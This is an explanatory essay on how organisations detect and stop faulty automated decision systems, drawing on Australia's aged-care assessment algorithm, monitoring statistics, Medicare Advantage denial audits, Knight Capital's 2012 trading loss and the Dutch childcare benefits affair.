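Critics soon produced individual cases. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr told the Australian Senate about a person with motor neurone disease who had sought more support, and said he was increasingly worried that assessors could not override the algorithm. The disease progressively weakens the muscles, often quickly. If a questionnaire mostly records what people can do on the day, it will tend to understate the needs of anyone whose condition is about to get much worse. That error would affect a class of people, but one case can't establish it, because the case could also have resulted from a wrong answer on the form.

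The Inspector-General of Aged Care (2026), an independent watchdog, told a Senate inquiry in July that several features of the programme too often hastened people's decline and their move into hospital or residential care. She cited flaws in the tool, long waits, rising prices and charges to users, so her submission does not show how much of the harm the algorithm caused.

She also argued that complaints are not enough to protect people's rights. Making a formal complaint is hardest for people who are frail, traumatised or without family support, and complaints usually come after the harm. If people with dementia complain less often than others, a tool that underestimates their needs can generate few complaints about dementia. An applicant assigned level 3 also cannot know whether people with similar needs elsewhere get level 3 or level 5.

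The Inspector-General accepted that the tool was meant to make assessments consistent, but thought that it and other features of the programme also served to ration care and limit spending. Whether a level that is too low counts as a mismatch therefore depends on what the government wants the algorithm to do. The level is an error if the algorithm is supposed to measure need, but it may be exactly what the designers intended if the algorithm is supposed to divide a fixed budget. In that case, the dispute is about the budget. An override would help with the error, but it would not increase the funding Parliament has provided for care.

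### The Ombudsman, the Senate and the next reviews

The Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Public information did not adequately explain how answers produced results, and the Ombudsman described the tool as a "technological black box". The department had not followed the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on publishing and auditing the rules behind automated decisions, or its call for plain-language explanations and a route to review. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use this information to reproduce people's results.

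The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or determine how often people received a wrong one. Its findings support the claim that the department ran the system badly, but they do not establish whether the algorithm assigns the right levels. The evidence the department cites does not establish this either, because it does not compare the current tool's levels with an independent judgment of need.

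The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision if a result was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. A power to override results would probably help people whose assessors recognised an obvious error. The bail study is a reason to limit that power and check how officials use it, but the algorithm used in aged care is itself unproven.

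The Senate had already referred the programme to its Community Affairs References Committee on 4 November 2025, three days after the launch, and set a reporting date of 24 November 2026, according to the committee's *Support at Home Program*. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that the committee's interim report called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors could override the algorithm. The committee also blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care, going further than the Ombudsman.

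The government expects to open a route to review in January 2027, but only for exceptional circumstances. That may help a person whose situation the questionnaire plainly fails to capture, but it is less suited to an error that affects thousands of people in the same way, because their circumstances are not exceptional.

An independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities is due to report in the first half of 2027, up to 20 months after the override was restricted. Unlike individual assessors and complainants, the review could have experienced clinicians assess a sample of people without seeing the algorithm's results, then compare their assessments with those results. Clinicians sometimes disagree with each other, so some differences would reflect ordinary variation. But ordinary variation would be unlikely to explain a consistent pattern of clinicians placing people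 with a particular condition two levels higher than the algorithm did.

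## How can an organisation detect the mismatch early?

The review of Australia's aged-care tool may establish whether the tool's funding levels are right, but only long after the government restricted overrides. An organisation that wants to detect a mismatch sooner has to collect evidence from the first day of use. The table lists six signals it can monitor.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Usual delay |
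|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the inputs | A new mix of cases, a broken data feed, a redesigned form | A wrong target, or a changed relation between inputs and outcome | Days |
| Recorded outcomes | A changed relation between inputs and outcome | A wrong target, or harm that the decision itself causes | Weeks to years |
| A second measure closer to the goal | A target that no longer tracks the goal | Which step is at fault | Weeks to months |
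| Random audit | Any fairly common error that a full check would uncover | Rare errors, and mistakes the auditors share | Days to weeks |
| Cases decided without the system | Harm or benefit from the system, feedback loops | Faults that the alternative shares | Months |
| Complaints and appeals | A specific fault, a sudden change | How common the fault is | Days to months |

### What organisations monitor now

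*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people who build or run machine learning systems in 11 countries. Of these, 77% monitored their systems in use, most often with automated tools (47%), followed by manual checks (19%), user feedback (9%) and a mixture (2%). Naveed and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, in which most models in use were not monitored at all. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for organisations in general. Most of the 91 answered an advert or a direct message on social media, and the rest came from a paid panel.

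Sixty per cent of respondents said they usually found and fixed a problem within two days, but they could only report problems they had noticed. The most common were poor model performance, slow responses and overloaded infrastructure. A system that had been calculating the wrong quantity for three years without anyone realising would not have appeared in their answers.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic papers, product pages and other sources. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring tool or method, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or in controlled conditions, and nine tested it in live use. Vendors' websites made up 39 of the 94 sources, so some evaluations may have been done but not published. The tools mostly tracked speed, running costs, safety, and changes in inputs or predictions. Only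 two sources described monitoring the relation between inputs and outcomes, and none covered the whole path from incoming data to the effect on the people using the results.

### Changes in the inputs

Inputs are the easiest thing to monitor because they arrive with every case. Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the current mix of cases with the mix at launch. The organisation sorts cases into groups and calculates

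PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

where a is a group's actual share now, e is its expected share from launch, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose a lender's applicants were half renters and half homeowners at launch, and are now 60% renters and 40% homeowners. Then

PSI = (0.6 − 0.5) ln(0.6/0.5) + (0.4 − 0.5) ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.018 + 0.022 ≈ 0.04.

No term can be negative, so a rise in one group doesn't cancel a fall in another. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the usual rule of thumb that an index below 0.1 means no substantial change and an index of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2 instead. By either standard, the shift from 50/50 to 60/40 is negligible. Renters would have to reach about 74%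 for the index to pass 0.25. In the earlier lending example, where self-employed people went from a tenth to half of the applicants, the index would have been 0.88.

These rules of thumb don't account for the number of cases. Even if nothing has changed, a small sample will differ from the launch data by chance. With k groups, n new cases and a large launch sample, the index then averages about (k − 1)/n. For ten groups and 50 cases, that is 0.18, which is close to the alarm level.

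*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on American income data in which nothing changed. With an alarm level of 0.2, the index raised a false alarm on all 30 days when there were 50 cases a day, on 29 days with 100 cases, on about 12 with 150, on fewer than two with 200, and on none with 300 or more. The rival Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave false alarms on an average of less than half a day in 30. This is surprisingly low, because if the test had checked each of the 14 data fields separately at the usual 5% level, chance alone should have triggered it on about half of the days. It is therefore unclear how many fields the test covered. The result for the index is more convincing because it fits the theory.

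Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because tests then flag changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues consider a bank whose customers go from 50% to 50.5% male, with 100,000 customers in each sample. This change is highly significant under the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (p = 0.0015), although no lender would care about it. They suggest simulating thousands of samples of the same size from the customer mix at launch and recording how large the index gets by chance. A bank could then investigate only changes that are both larger than chance would produce and large enough to matter.

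An alarm doesn't identify the cause either. If a new lender runs credit checks on everyone for marketing purposes, every applicant will have one more recent enquiry on file and look riskier, without being any less likely to repay. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) makes the related point that a method that monitors only inputs will react to shifts that don't affect the model's performance.

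Stable inputs are even weaker evidence that a rule works. The index stays at zero when higher energy bills make more borrowers default. It also stays at zero if a rule was wrong from the start, because it compares today's cases with those at launch. HMRC's unchanged match rate for Child Benefit had a similar limitation.

### Outcomes that arrive late

An organisation can check its predictions directly against outcomes, but it may have to wait for them. For a bank that predicts default within 12 months, the wait is a year. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100 customers with a predicted default rate of 5%. The bank expects five defaults, but even if the prediction is right, there is a 6% chance of nine or more. The bank would therefore need many more customers, or more time, to distinguish a faulty model from bad luck.

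In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) calls this wait the blind period and tests how well indirect signals detect drift during it. Solozobov introduced artificial drift into a dataset of about 590,000 card transactions and withheld the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. A combination of signals detected every case in which the inputs changed, whether or not the relation between inputs and fraud also changed, but no case in which only that relation changed. This is a simulation by one independent researcher, but the negative result is bound to hold more widely, because unchanged inputs contain no information about a changed outcome. This limitation is particularly worrying in fraud, where criminals try to make their transactions look ordinary.

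Other methods estimate a model's accuracy before the outcomes arrive. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes the simplest, which averages the model's confidence in its own predictions. Suppose the lender's model predicts with 96% confidence that each borrower will repay. The estimated accuracy is 96%, which is correct if 4% default. If higher energy bills push the default rate to 9%, actual accuracy drops to 91%, but the estimate stays at 96%. The method assumes that the model's confidence is still justified, which is what the lender needs to check.

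Reweighting is more useful when only the mix of cases has changed. If the lender knows its model's error rates for employees and for self-employed people, it can calculate the overall error rate for any new mix of the two without waiting to see who repays. This assumes that the chance of the outcome for each kind of case, P(Y | X), has not changed. A data fault can break this assumption even if people's behaviour hasn't changed.

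*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a model that predicts which users of a music service will cancel. In one scenario, users became less active. In another, the software failed to link half of the users to their listening records and entered zero for their activity. Recorded activity fell in both scenarios, but users became more likely to cancel only in the first. The table shows how far each method's estimate was from the model's actual F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

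| What happened | Assume nothing changed | Reweight for a new mix of users | Assume only the records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half of the activity records were lost | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption is true, but can be worse than doing nothing when it isn't. When records were lost and the mix of users changed at the same time, neither correction beat assuming that nothing had changed. Leest and colleagues propose logging whether each step of the data pipeline worked, then reproducing both changes on old cases with known outcomes. In tests on real data with simulated faults, this generally improved the estimates, but an organisation can only apply it to steps it has thought to log.

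An organisation still needs outcomes to confirm that the relation between inputs and outcome has changed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) therefore recommends comparing inputs and outcomes together, which requires a hospital to obtain outcomes for at least some patients. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a rule that can reduce needless alarms by responding only when a model's losses have risen by more than a tolerated amount. The rule also limits the chance of a false alarm as it checks cases one after another.

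### Outcomes that the decision altered

Waiting for outcomes doesn't help much if the decision has changed them, as when a preventive drug works and makes a sound risk model look wrong. One option is to monitor only untreated patients. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) warns that this can increase false alarms. Untreated patients are mostly those the model rated low-risk, and the group changes as doctors' trust in the model changes. In simulations, it could also take longer to detect that a model had deteriorated when doctors trusted it too much, presumably because few high-risk patients were left untreated.

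*Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) found that when researchers use past records to judge models that trigger treatment, without data from an intervention, their evaluations either measure nothing meaningful, depend on strong assumptions, or show only the best that the model could achieve. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes using interventions to test whether predictions affect outcomes.

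### A second measure, closer to the goal

These methods cannot expose a wrong target because, like tests on past cases, they judge the system against that target. The benefits office needs information from outside the system, such as the share of flagged debts that are confirmed when someone reads the claimant's payslips. A hospital that selects patients by predicted cost could also count each patient's chronic illnesses. If this second measure is too expensive to collect for everyone, the organisation can collect it regularly for a sample.

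It can then check whether the two measures still agree. In the ranking system that Pandey describes, the team found that the items with the most clicks did not have high long-term value. If the team had made that comparison every month, it might have noticed the problem before satisfaction had declined for several weeks.

Staff overrides can serve as a second measure. Pandey describes a system that had to answer within 100–150 milliseconds. When it was busy, it skipped some of its usual data lookups and used a simpler model. Response times and error rates looked healthy while the decisions got worse. The team discovered this by comparing slow periods with how often people accepted or overrode the results.

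A second measure is still a proxy. User satisfaction can fall because a competitor has improved, and a patient can have many illnesses that extra appointments won't help. If managers train the model on the second measure or pay bonuses for it, it will probably lose its value as an independent check. Linking technical figures to real effects is also hard. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, ten sources reported this difficulty and only three offered any help with it.

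### Random audits

A random audit avoids the need to guess which cases are suspicious. If a share p of decisions is wrong and auditors fully check m cases drawn at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

If 2% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98^150) of including at least one wrong decision. Much smaller samples are enough to find common errors. In the invented benefits office, 10% of flags were wrong in the same way, so an audit of 30 random flags in the first week would have had a 96% chance of including at least one of these errors.

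If auditors find no errors in m cases, they can still put an upper bound on the error rate p. The highest rate that would leave at least a 5% chance of a clean audit satisfies (1 − p)^m = 0.05, which gives p of about 3/m. The upper bound is therefore about 2% after 150 cases with no errors, and about 1% after 300.

These figures assume that auditors recognise every error. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding an error when 2% of decisions are wrong falls from 95% to 78%. If they use the same problem description as the system, they may recognise none. To find out what the cleaner was entitled to, the auditor has to ask how often she is paid.

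Reviewers also have to check a case from its beginning. Pandey describes a system whose first step confused a client's record with a near-duplicate. The later steps fetched and assessed the wrong profile without error and passed their own checks, so the final result looked coherent. A reviewer who examined any one of those later steps would have found nothing wrong.

A simple random sample is poor at finding rare errors. If the system is wrong only for a group that makes up 0.2% of cases, an audit of 150 cases has a 26% chance of including anyone from that group, and raising the chance to 95% would take about 1,500 cases. The organisation can instead draw extra cases from small groups it has reason to worry about, then weight each group by its true share when calculating the overall error rate. In HMRC's first rollout, a random sample of 150 cases would have included only about five from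 Northern Ireland. A separate audit of 50 families there would have been a much better test of the land-border problem, but someone would have had to recognise beforehand that the border might matter.

The Office of Inspector General at the US health department (OIG, 2022) audited a random sample of denials by Medicare Advantage plans, private insurers that the government pays to cover mostly older people. The sample contained 250 refusals to approve care in advance and 250 refusals to pay, all from one week in June 2019 and from 15 of the largest insurers. Coding experts reviewed every file, and doctors examined the medical records in some of them.

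OIG found that 13% of the refusals to approve care and 18% of the refusals to pay concerned requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Most of the wrong payment refusals came from staff errors, such as overlooking a document, or from systems that insurers had not programmed or updated correctly. Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* reports that about 1,631 of nearly 12,300 refusals to approve care that week were wrong, which would be almost 85,000 in a year.

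With a sample of about 250, chance could move the 13% by roughly four percentage points either way. The audit also looked only at denials, so it didn't measure how often insurers approved care they should have refused. To measure both kinds of error, an organisation has to sample approvals as well as denials.

### Cases decided without the system

An audit can show that a decision was wrong, but not always whether people would have been better off without the system. To find that out, the organisation needs a comparison group. It can choose a small share of cases at random, decide them in some other way and compare their outcomes with those of the cases the system decided.

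Suppose the benefits office finds 10,000 discrepancies and gives a random 500 of them to caseworkers, who phone the claimant before deciding. Three months later, 12% of the claimants the software handled are behind with their rent, compared with 8% of those the caseworkers handled. That four-point gap is about three times what chance would typically produce with groups of this size, so the software is very probably causing harm. The office can learn this without knowing anything about four-weekly pay. To detect a one-point gap as reliably, it would need about 16 times as many cases in the comparison group.

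Random comparison also breaks feedback loops. If a police force used a coin toss to assign a tenth of its patrols between two districts and kept those patrols' records separate, it could compare the districts without relying on old crime counts.

Comparisons without random assignment are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues report that the number of people jailed before trial in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced algorithmic risk assessment. But other reforms often arrive at the same time as such tools, so the algorithm may not account for all of the fall. The model also has to be compared with a realistic alternative. Without it, an agency would probably use fixed priority categories or its staff's judgment, which may be worse.

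A comparison can fail because staff ignore the system. In an early trial that Liu and colleagues describe, researchers randomly gave some caseworkers access to a tool that recommended employment programmes for jobseekers. The caseworkers mostly ignored its recommendations, so the trial provided little evidence of whether they were good.

The main objection to assigning people at random is ethical, since some will get a worse decision by chance. The objection is strong if the organisation already has good evidence that one method is better, or if a mistake could kill someone. It is weaker if nobody knows which method is better, because giving everyone the new system is then also an experiment, but one that the organisation can't learn from.

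The organisation can reduce the risk by leaving out urgent cases, randomising only cases near the threshold, or introducing the system in one office after another in an order decided by lot. It should also decide in advance how large a difference would end the comparison. The cost is often modest. If a caseworker's decision costs £20 more than the software's, the 500 comparison cases cost an extra £10,000.

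### Complaints and appeals

Complaints cost little to collect and often contain details that are missing from an organisation's data, but they are a poor measure of the error rate. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, people appeal against 200 of them, and the agency overturns 100. It might report that half of its decisions are wrong, since half of the appeals succeeded, or that only 1% are, since it overturned 100 of 10,000.

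An agency can't work out its overall error rate from appeals alone. Suppose it makes 10,000 automated decisions, 200 are appealed, and 100 of those appeals succeed. Even if every appeal was judged correctly, the agency knows only that 100 decisions were wrong and 100 were right. Its error rate could be anywhere from 1%, if the other 9,800 decisions were all right, to 99%, if they were all wrong.

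A random audit gives a much narrower range. If the agency fully checks 400 of the 10,000 decisions, selected at random whether or not anyone appealed, and finds 16 wrong, its best estimate of the error rate is 4%, and the true rate probably lies between about 2% and 6%. By that estimate, about 400 people received a wrong decision, and appeals corrected only 100 of them.

People appealed against 7.5% of Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals to approve care in 2019, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, from KFF, an American health-policy research organisation. About 83% of appeals succeeded in 2022, and the share was similar in each year from 2019 to 2021. That means insurers overturned about 6% of all their refusals in 2019. Appeals don't show how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong, so the share of all refusals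 that were wrong could have been anywhere from 6% to nearly 99%.

The random audit found that 13% of refusals were wrong. Generalising from the appeals would have overestimated this rate about sixfold, and counting only the overturned refusals would have underestimated it by half. If the two sets of figures are comparable, appeals corrected at most about half of the wrong refusals. The true share may be lower, since Advisory Board (2022), a healthcare research firm, reports that insurers reversed their refusals in only about 3% of the cases in the audit. The comparison between the appeals and the audit is rough, because the audit covered one week and 15 insurers, and some appeals succeed on new evidence that the insurer didn't have when it refused.

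The same uncertainty affects newer figures. KFF found that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, and that people appealed against 11.5% of the refusals and won 80.7% of those appeals. Nobody challenged the other refusals, about 3.6 million. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* gives more recent success rates of 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43% in plans sold on public insurance marketplaces. The success rate will also be higher wherever only people with very strong cases appeal, so these differences don't prove that Medicare Advantage insurers make the most mistakes.

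Complaints are much better at revealing what is wrong. When the cleaner objects, an alert caseworker can search the records for other people who had two paydays in one month and were flagged. That single search produces a list of everyone affected by the same mistake. The Australian department failed to do this when it corrected Robodebt debts one by one.

A sudden rise in calls is also a useful warning, though it can't provide an error rate. If an office normally gets 40 calls a week, the number will usually vary by chance between about 27 and 53. A week with 70 calls means something has changed, which could be the system, the wording of a letter or a news report. Someone should listen to the calls to find out. It is best to count calls per open case, because the total will rise with the number of cases. HMRC's calls about Child Benefit rose even as a share of open enquiries, so the growing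 number of enquiries alone could not explain the increase.

A low number of complaints is weak evidence that the decisions are correct, because the people worst affected may be the least able to complain, as in aged care. An organisation can also reduce complaints without reducing errors, for example by leaving its telephone number off its letters.

### Who should receive the signals, and when should they act?

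Signals are often ignored because nobody is responsible for them. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 30 of the 94 sources mentioned unclear responsibilities or missing skills, and 31 mentioned the difficulty of tracing a fault to its cause. Software usually detects problems and sends alerts, but people have to choose the limits that trigger those alerts and investigate the problems.

Engineers should receive alerts about missing data, but they may not know that benefit law counts income by the fortnight, so audit results and appeals should also go to people who understand the policy. One named official should see all the signals together and have the authority to stop the system. That official should not be judged mainly on the savings the system produces, since a false debt looks like a saving at first.

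The limits should depend on what is at stake. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) distinguishes between detecting a change in performance and limiting how many people a faulty model affects. An organisation that cares about the people affected may need to act before it is certain. For inputs, du Pisanie and colleagues discuss a measure based on the largest relative change in any group's share. A rise from 50% to 60%, for example, is a 20% change. The bank sets a lower limit for models that could cost it more.

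The organisation can calculate the share of wrong decisions above which it should pause and investigate. Suppose the benefits office flags 2,000 people a week, each wrong deduction costs a claimant £150, and pausing deductions for a week to investigate would cost the office £6,000. If a share p of the flags is wrong, another week of deductions costs claimants 2,000 × p × £150 = £300,000p, which exceeds £6,000 once p is above 2%. The limit should be lower if the office gives a pound taken from a poor household more weight than a pound of its own budget.

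The office can turn this into a rule to audit 150 flags a week and pause if three or more are wrong. The rule will trigger a pause in 98% of weeks if the true error rate is 5%, and in about 4% of weeks, or roughly twice a year, if it is 0.5%. Those two unnecessary pauses would cost £12,000 a year, while a 5% error rate would cost claimants £15,000 every week.

The rule is for deciding when to pause, but the office shouldn't wait for a third error to investigate. If the first wrong flag was one caseworker's mistake, the office can correct it and carry on. If it came from the rule that produces the flags, as the cleaner's did, the same error is already affecting everyone in her position, and the office should look for them that day.

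## How are faulty systems stopped and their harm repaired?

Even when an organisation knows that its system is making wrong decisions, it often stops using it only after the people affected and their supporters have campaigned for this.

### What leads to a stop

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful. The algorithms included hand-written rules and machine-learning models, with uses ranging from benefits and policing to chatbots. In 24 cases, organisations had abandoned the algorithm in at least one place where they had used it or planned to. The researchers built a timeline for each case from news articles, court documents and other public material, and sorted the events into six phases. The phases can overlap or repeat, and some cases skip one.

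| Phase | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The public learns that the algorithm exists or does harm | Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for over a year before a report revealed it |
| Diagnosis | Critics gather evidence about how it works | Home-care nurses in Missouri filled in assessments to help estimate how a proposed formula would affect 1,200 patients |
| Dissemination | Critics take their concerns to a wider audience | Oregon halted a four-year-old child-welfare pilot two weeks after an Associated Press story |
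| Dialogue | The owner responds to its critics | An official at an American eating-disorder charity accused a critic of its chatbot of lying, then withdrew the accusation |
| Decision | The owner keeps, repairs or drops the algorithm, or a court or legislature forces it to stop | Idaho settled a case over home-care budgets after the claimants' lawyers had worked 2,000 hours on it |
| Death | The owner moves to another process, and people seek redress | British exam boards replaced algorithmic grades with teachers' assessments |

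In Arkansas, this process took three years. The state had begun using a formula to set home care hours for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Many people with chronic disabilities lost so many hours that their lives changed drastically. One of them asked the state to go back to assessment by people, and nobody there could explain the cut. Officials resisted, and gave up the formula only after a state court invalidated it.

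The state paid $460,000 to three claimants. Hundreds of others with similar cuts received no compensation, and interRAI, the organisation that developed the formula, paid none of the settlement.

Johnson and colleagues identify seven factors that seem to affect whether an algorithm is stopped, and how fast. Consumer products were stopped faster than systems that governments used on people who might not know about them. Owners found it easier to drop a stand-alone chatbot than a formula on which a public service depended. Early public notice, press coverage, outsiders' ability to test the algorithm, and lawmakers willing to pass a ban also helped. A ban took far less time than a court case. In some cases, knowing why the owner wanted the algorithm helped critics, because they could then dispute its aims.

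The figure of 24 out of 40 is not a success rate, because Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public documentation and so will have missed systems that organisations dropped quietly and campaigns that nobody reported. That selection also weakens the finding about press coverage, since cases without any had little chance of entering the sample. Public documents may leave out an owner's real reasons, such as cost or pressure from shareholders. Johnson and colleagues call the work preliminary and offer the phases as a description of past campaigns, not a plan for new ones.

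Two cases that were not used to develop the pattern suggest it is a poor guide to when systems are stopped. Robodebt and HMRC's checks on Child Benefit both affected people who hadn't chosen to use them, and both attracted press coverage. HMRC paused its checks within weeks of a surge in calls, while Australia continued Robodebt for almost three years after critics publicly explained the error. One difference is that HMRC could add a payroll check and try again later, whereas Robodebt's expected savings depended on the averaging itself.

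### Why organisations delay

Governments find it hard to give up savings they have already counted. Australia had announced its expected savings before Robodebt's online system existed, so ending income averaging would have left a gap in the budget. Johnson and colleagues found that some owners openly aimed to reduce Medicaid spending. Some also valued automation because they thought nurses had too much empathy to cut people's hours.

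Stopping a system can also look like admitting liability. In one Robodebt case, the department set out to reduce the debt to nil so that the case would end. But delay increases the bill. Suppose the imaginary benefits office takes £30,000 a week from people who owe nothing, and already owes them £300,000 when its lawyers first raise doubts. If it continues for another thirty weeks, it will owe £1.2 million. An official who stops the system when the doubts are raised has to answer for the £300,000, but one who lets it run may leave the larger debt to a successor.

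There is weaker evidence that dependence on a supplier causes delay. A hospital can switch off a model it has bought, but usually can't rebuild it. More than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original Epic sepsis model three years after Epic replaced it, though they may have had other reasons for keeping it. Suppliers also have little incentive to withdraw a faulty product when the customer pays for the harm, as in Arkansas.

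A more practical obstacle is the lack of a fallback. After the Arkansas ruling, the state still had to decide how much care each person would get, and officials scrambled to train people to make the assessments. Officials who expect such a scramble have a reason to defend a system even if they doubt it.

There may be nobody responsible for stopping a faulty system. No single senior official was responsible for HMRC's use of travel data, and HMRC kept opening enquiries for weeks after calls from families began to rise. A named owner might have acted sooner, although this case can't prove it.

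Some delay in stopping a system is reasonable, because early complaints can be mistaken and switching off a system that works properly also hurts people. An organisation can often reduce the harm without shutting the system down completely. The benefits office, for example, could suspend deductions while it investigates but keep collecting the payroll data.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

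Knight Capital had much less time to decide. Its fault was a bug rather than a mismatch, but an organisation needs to be able to stop a system before knowing which kind of fault it has.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the American securities regulator, describes how the loss happened. Knight used software called a router to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to the markets. The router's servers still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

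In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers worked properly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market long after it had bought or sold what the customers wanted. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold without owning them. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

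Knight had warnings before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

A $2 million limit on the account where Knight's unwanted trades accumulated could also have helped, but nothing blocked new orders once the account exceeded it. If the $6.65 billion in positions built up evenly, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. Senior staff saw a large position growing in the account, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

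Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology staff therefore looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so a halt after five minutes would have limited it to roughly $50 million. The staff would not have needed to know what was wrong, only that the router was sending far more orders than it had received. Their attempted fix also shows that going back to an older version, like any other change, can make things worse if nobody has tested it.

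Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group. In October 2011, it had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. Knight then fixed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC imposed a $12 million penalty.

A stop control also needs a safe state to fall back to, which varies between systems. A trading firm can stop sending orders. A benefits office will usually do the least harm by continuing payments and suspending deductions, since people may need the money for rent that week.

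### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government pays working parents part of their childcare costs in advance, and the tax authority settles the exact amount later. For years, the authority held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the bill were not entitled to any benefit for that year. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court in such cases, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

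Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €10,000. The parents can prove payments of only €11,700. Under a proportional rule, they would keep the same share of the benefit, or €9,750, and repay €250. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they would repay the full €10,000, 40 times as much.

The authority also used a risk-scoring model to select claims for checking. AI Snake Oil's 2022 commentary *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* reports that the authority used the model for over six years from 2013, and that 30,000 parents were wrongly accused. It lists dual nationality as one of the model's inputs, but the Dutch data protection regulator found in 2020 that the input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that the authority kept separate records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities. On either account, the model gave some people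 higher risk scores because of their nationality.

Parents and their lawyers fought the demands for years before the affair became a national scandal. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's harsh treatment of more than 200 families who had used the same childcare agency. Journalists and members of parliament kept pressing for documents. People inside the government also raised warnings, including a lawyer named Sandra Palmen, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the following month. Palmen is now the junior minister in charge of compensating the parents.

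### The model's harm and the law's harm

The model affected who was checked, while the all-or-nothing rule determined how much a family lost if the authority found a gap in its paperwork. AI Snake Oil oversimplifies by attributing the disaster almost entirely to the model.

An invented example shows the difference between the two. Groups A and B each contain 10,000 families like the one above, and in each group one family in ten has a €300 gap in its receipts. The authority can check 800 families. A biased model selects 200 from group A and 600 from group B. The table shows how much the authority reclaims.

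| | Biased selection | Equal selection (400 from each group) |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing rule | €200,000 from A, €600,000 from B | €400,000 from each |
| Proportional rule | €5,000 from A, €15,000 from B | €10,000 from each |

Removing the bias alone would spread the harm evenly but leave the total at €800,000. A proportional rule alone would reduce the total to €20,000, but group B would still pay three times as much as group A. The government therefore had to correct both the bias and the rule. Selecting people by nationality would be unjust even if the sums were tiny.

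Harm in real cases can have several causes. The authority's fraud teams also investigated all the families at a childcare agency they suspected, so a family could lose its benefit without a high score from the model. Officials labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which prevented them from repaying in affordable instalments. A better model would have dealt with one source of harm but left the fraud teams' investigations, the label and the repayment rule in place.

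### What compensation has cost

The Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. About 70,000 people applied. The government had recognised 43,753 of them by the end of 2025, according to its answers to questions from the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). By then it had spent about €6.9 billion. It had budgeted €11.3 billion in all, or roughly €258,000 for each recognised parent. NPO Radio 1 reports that the budget was approaching €12 billion by October 2026.

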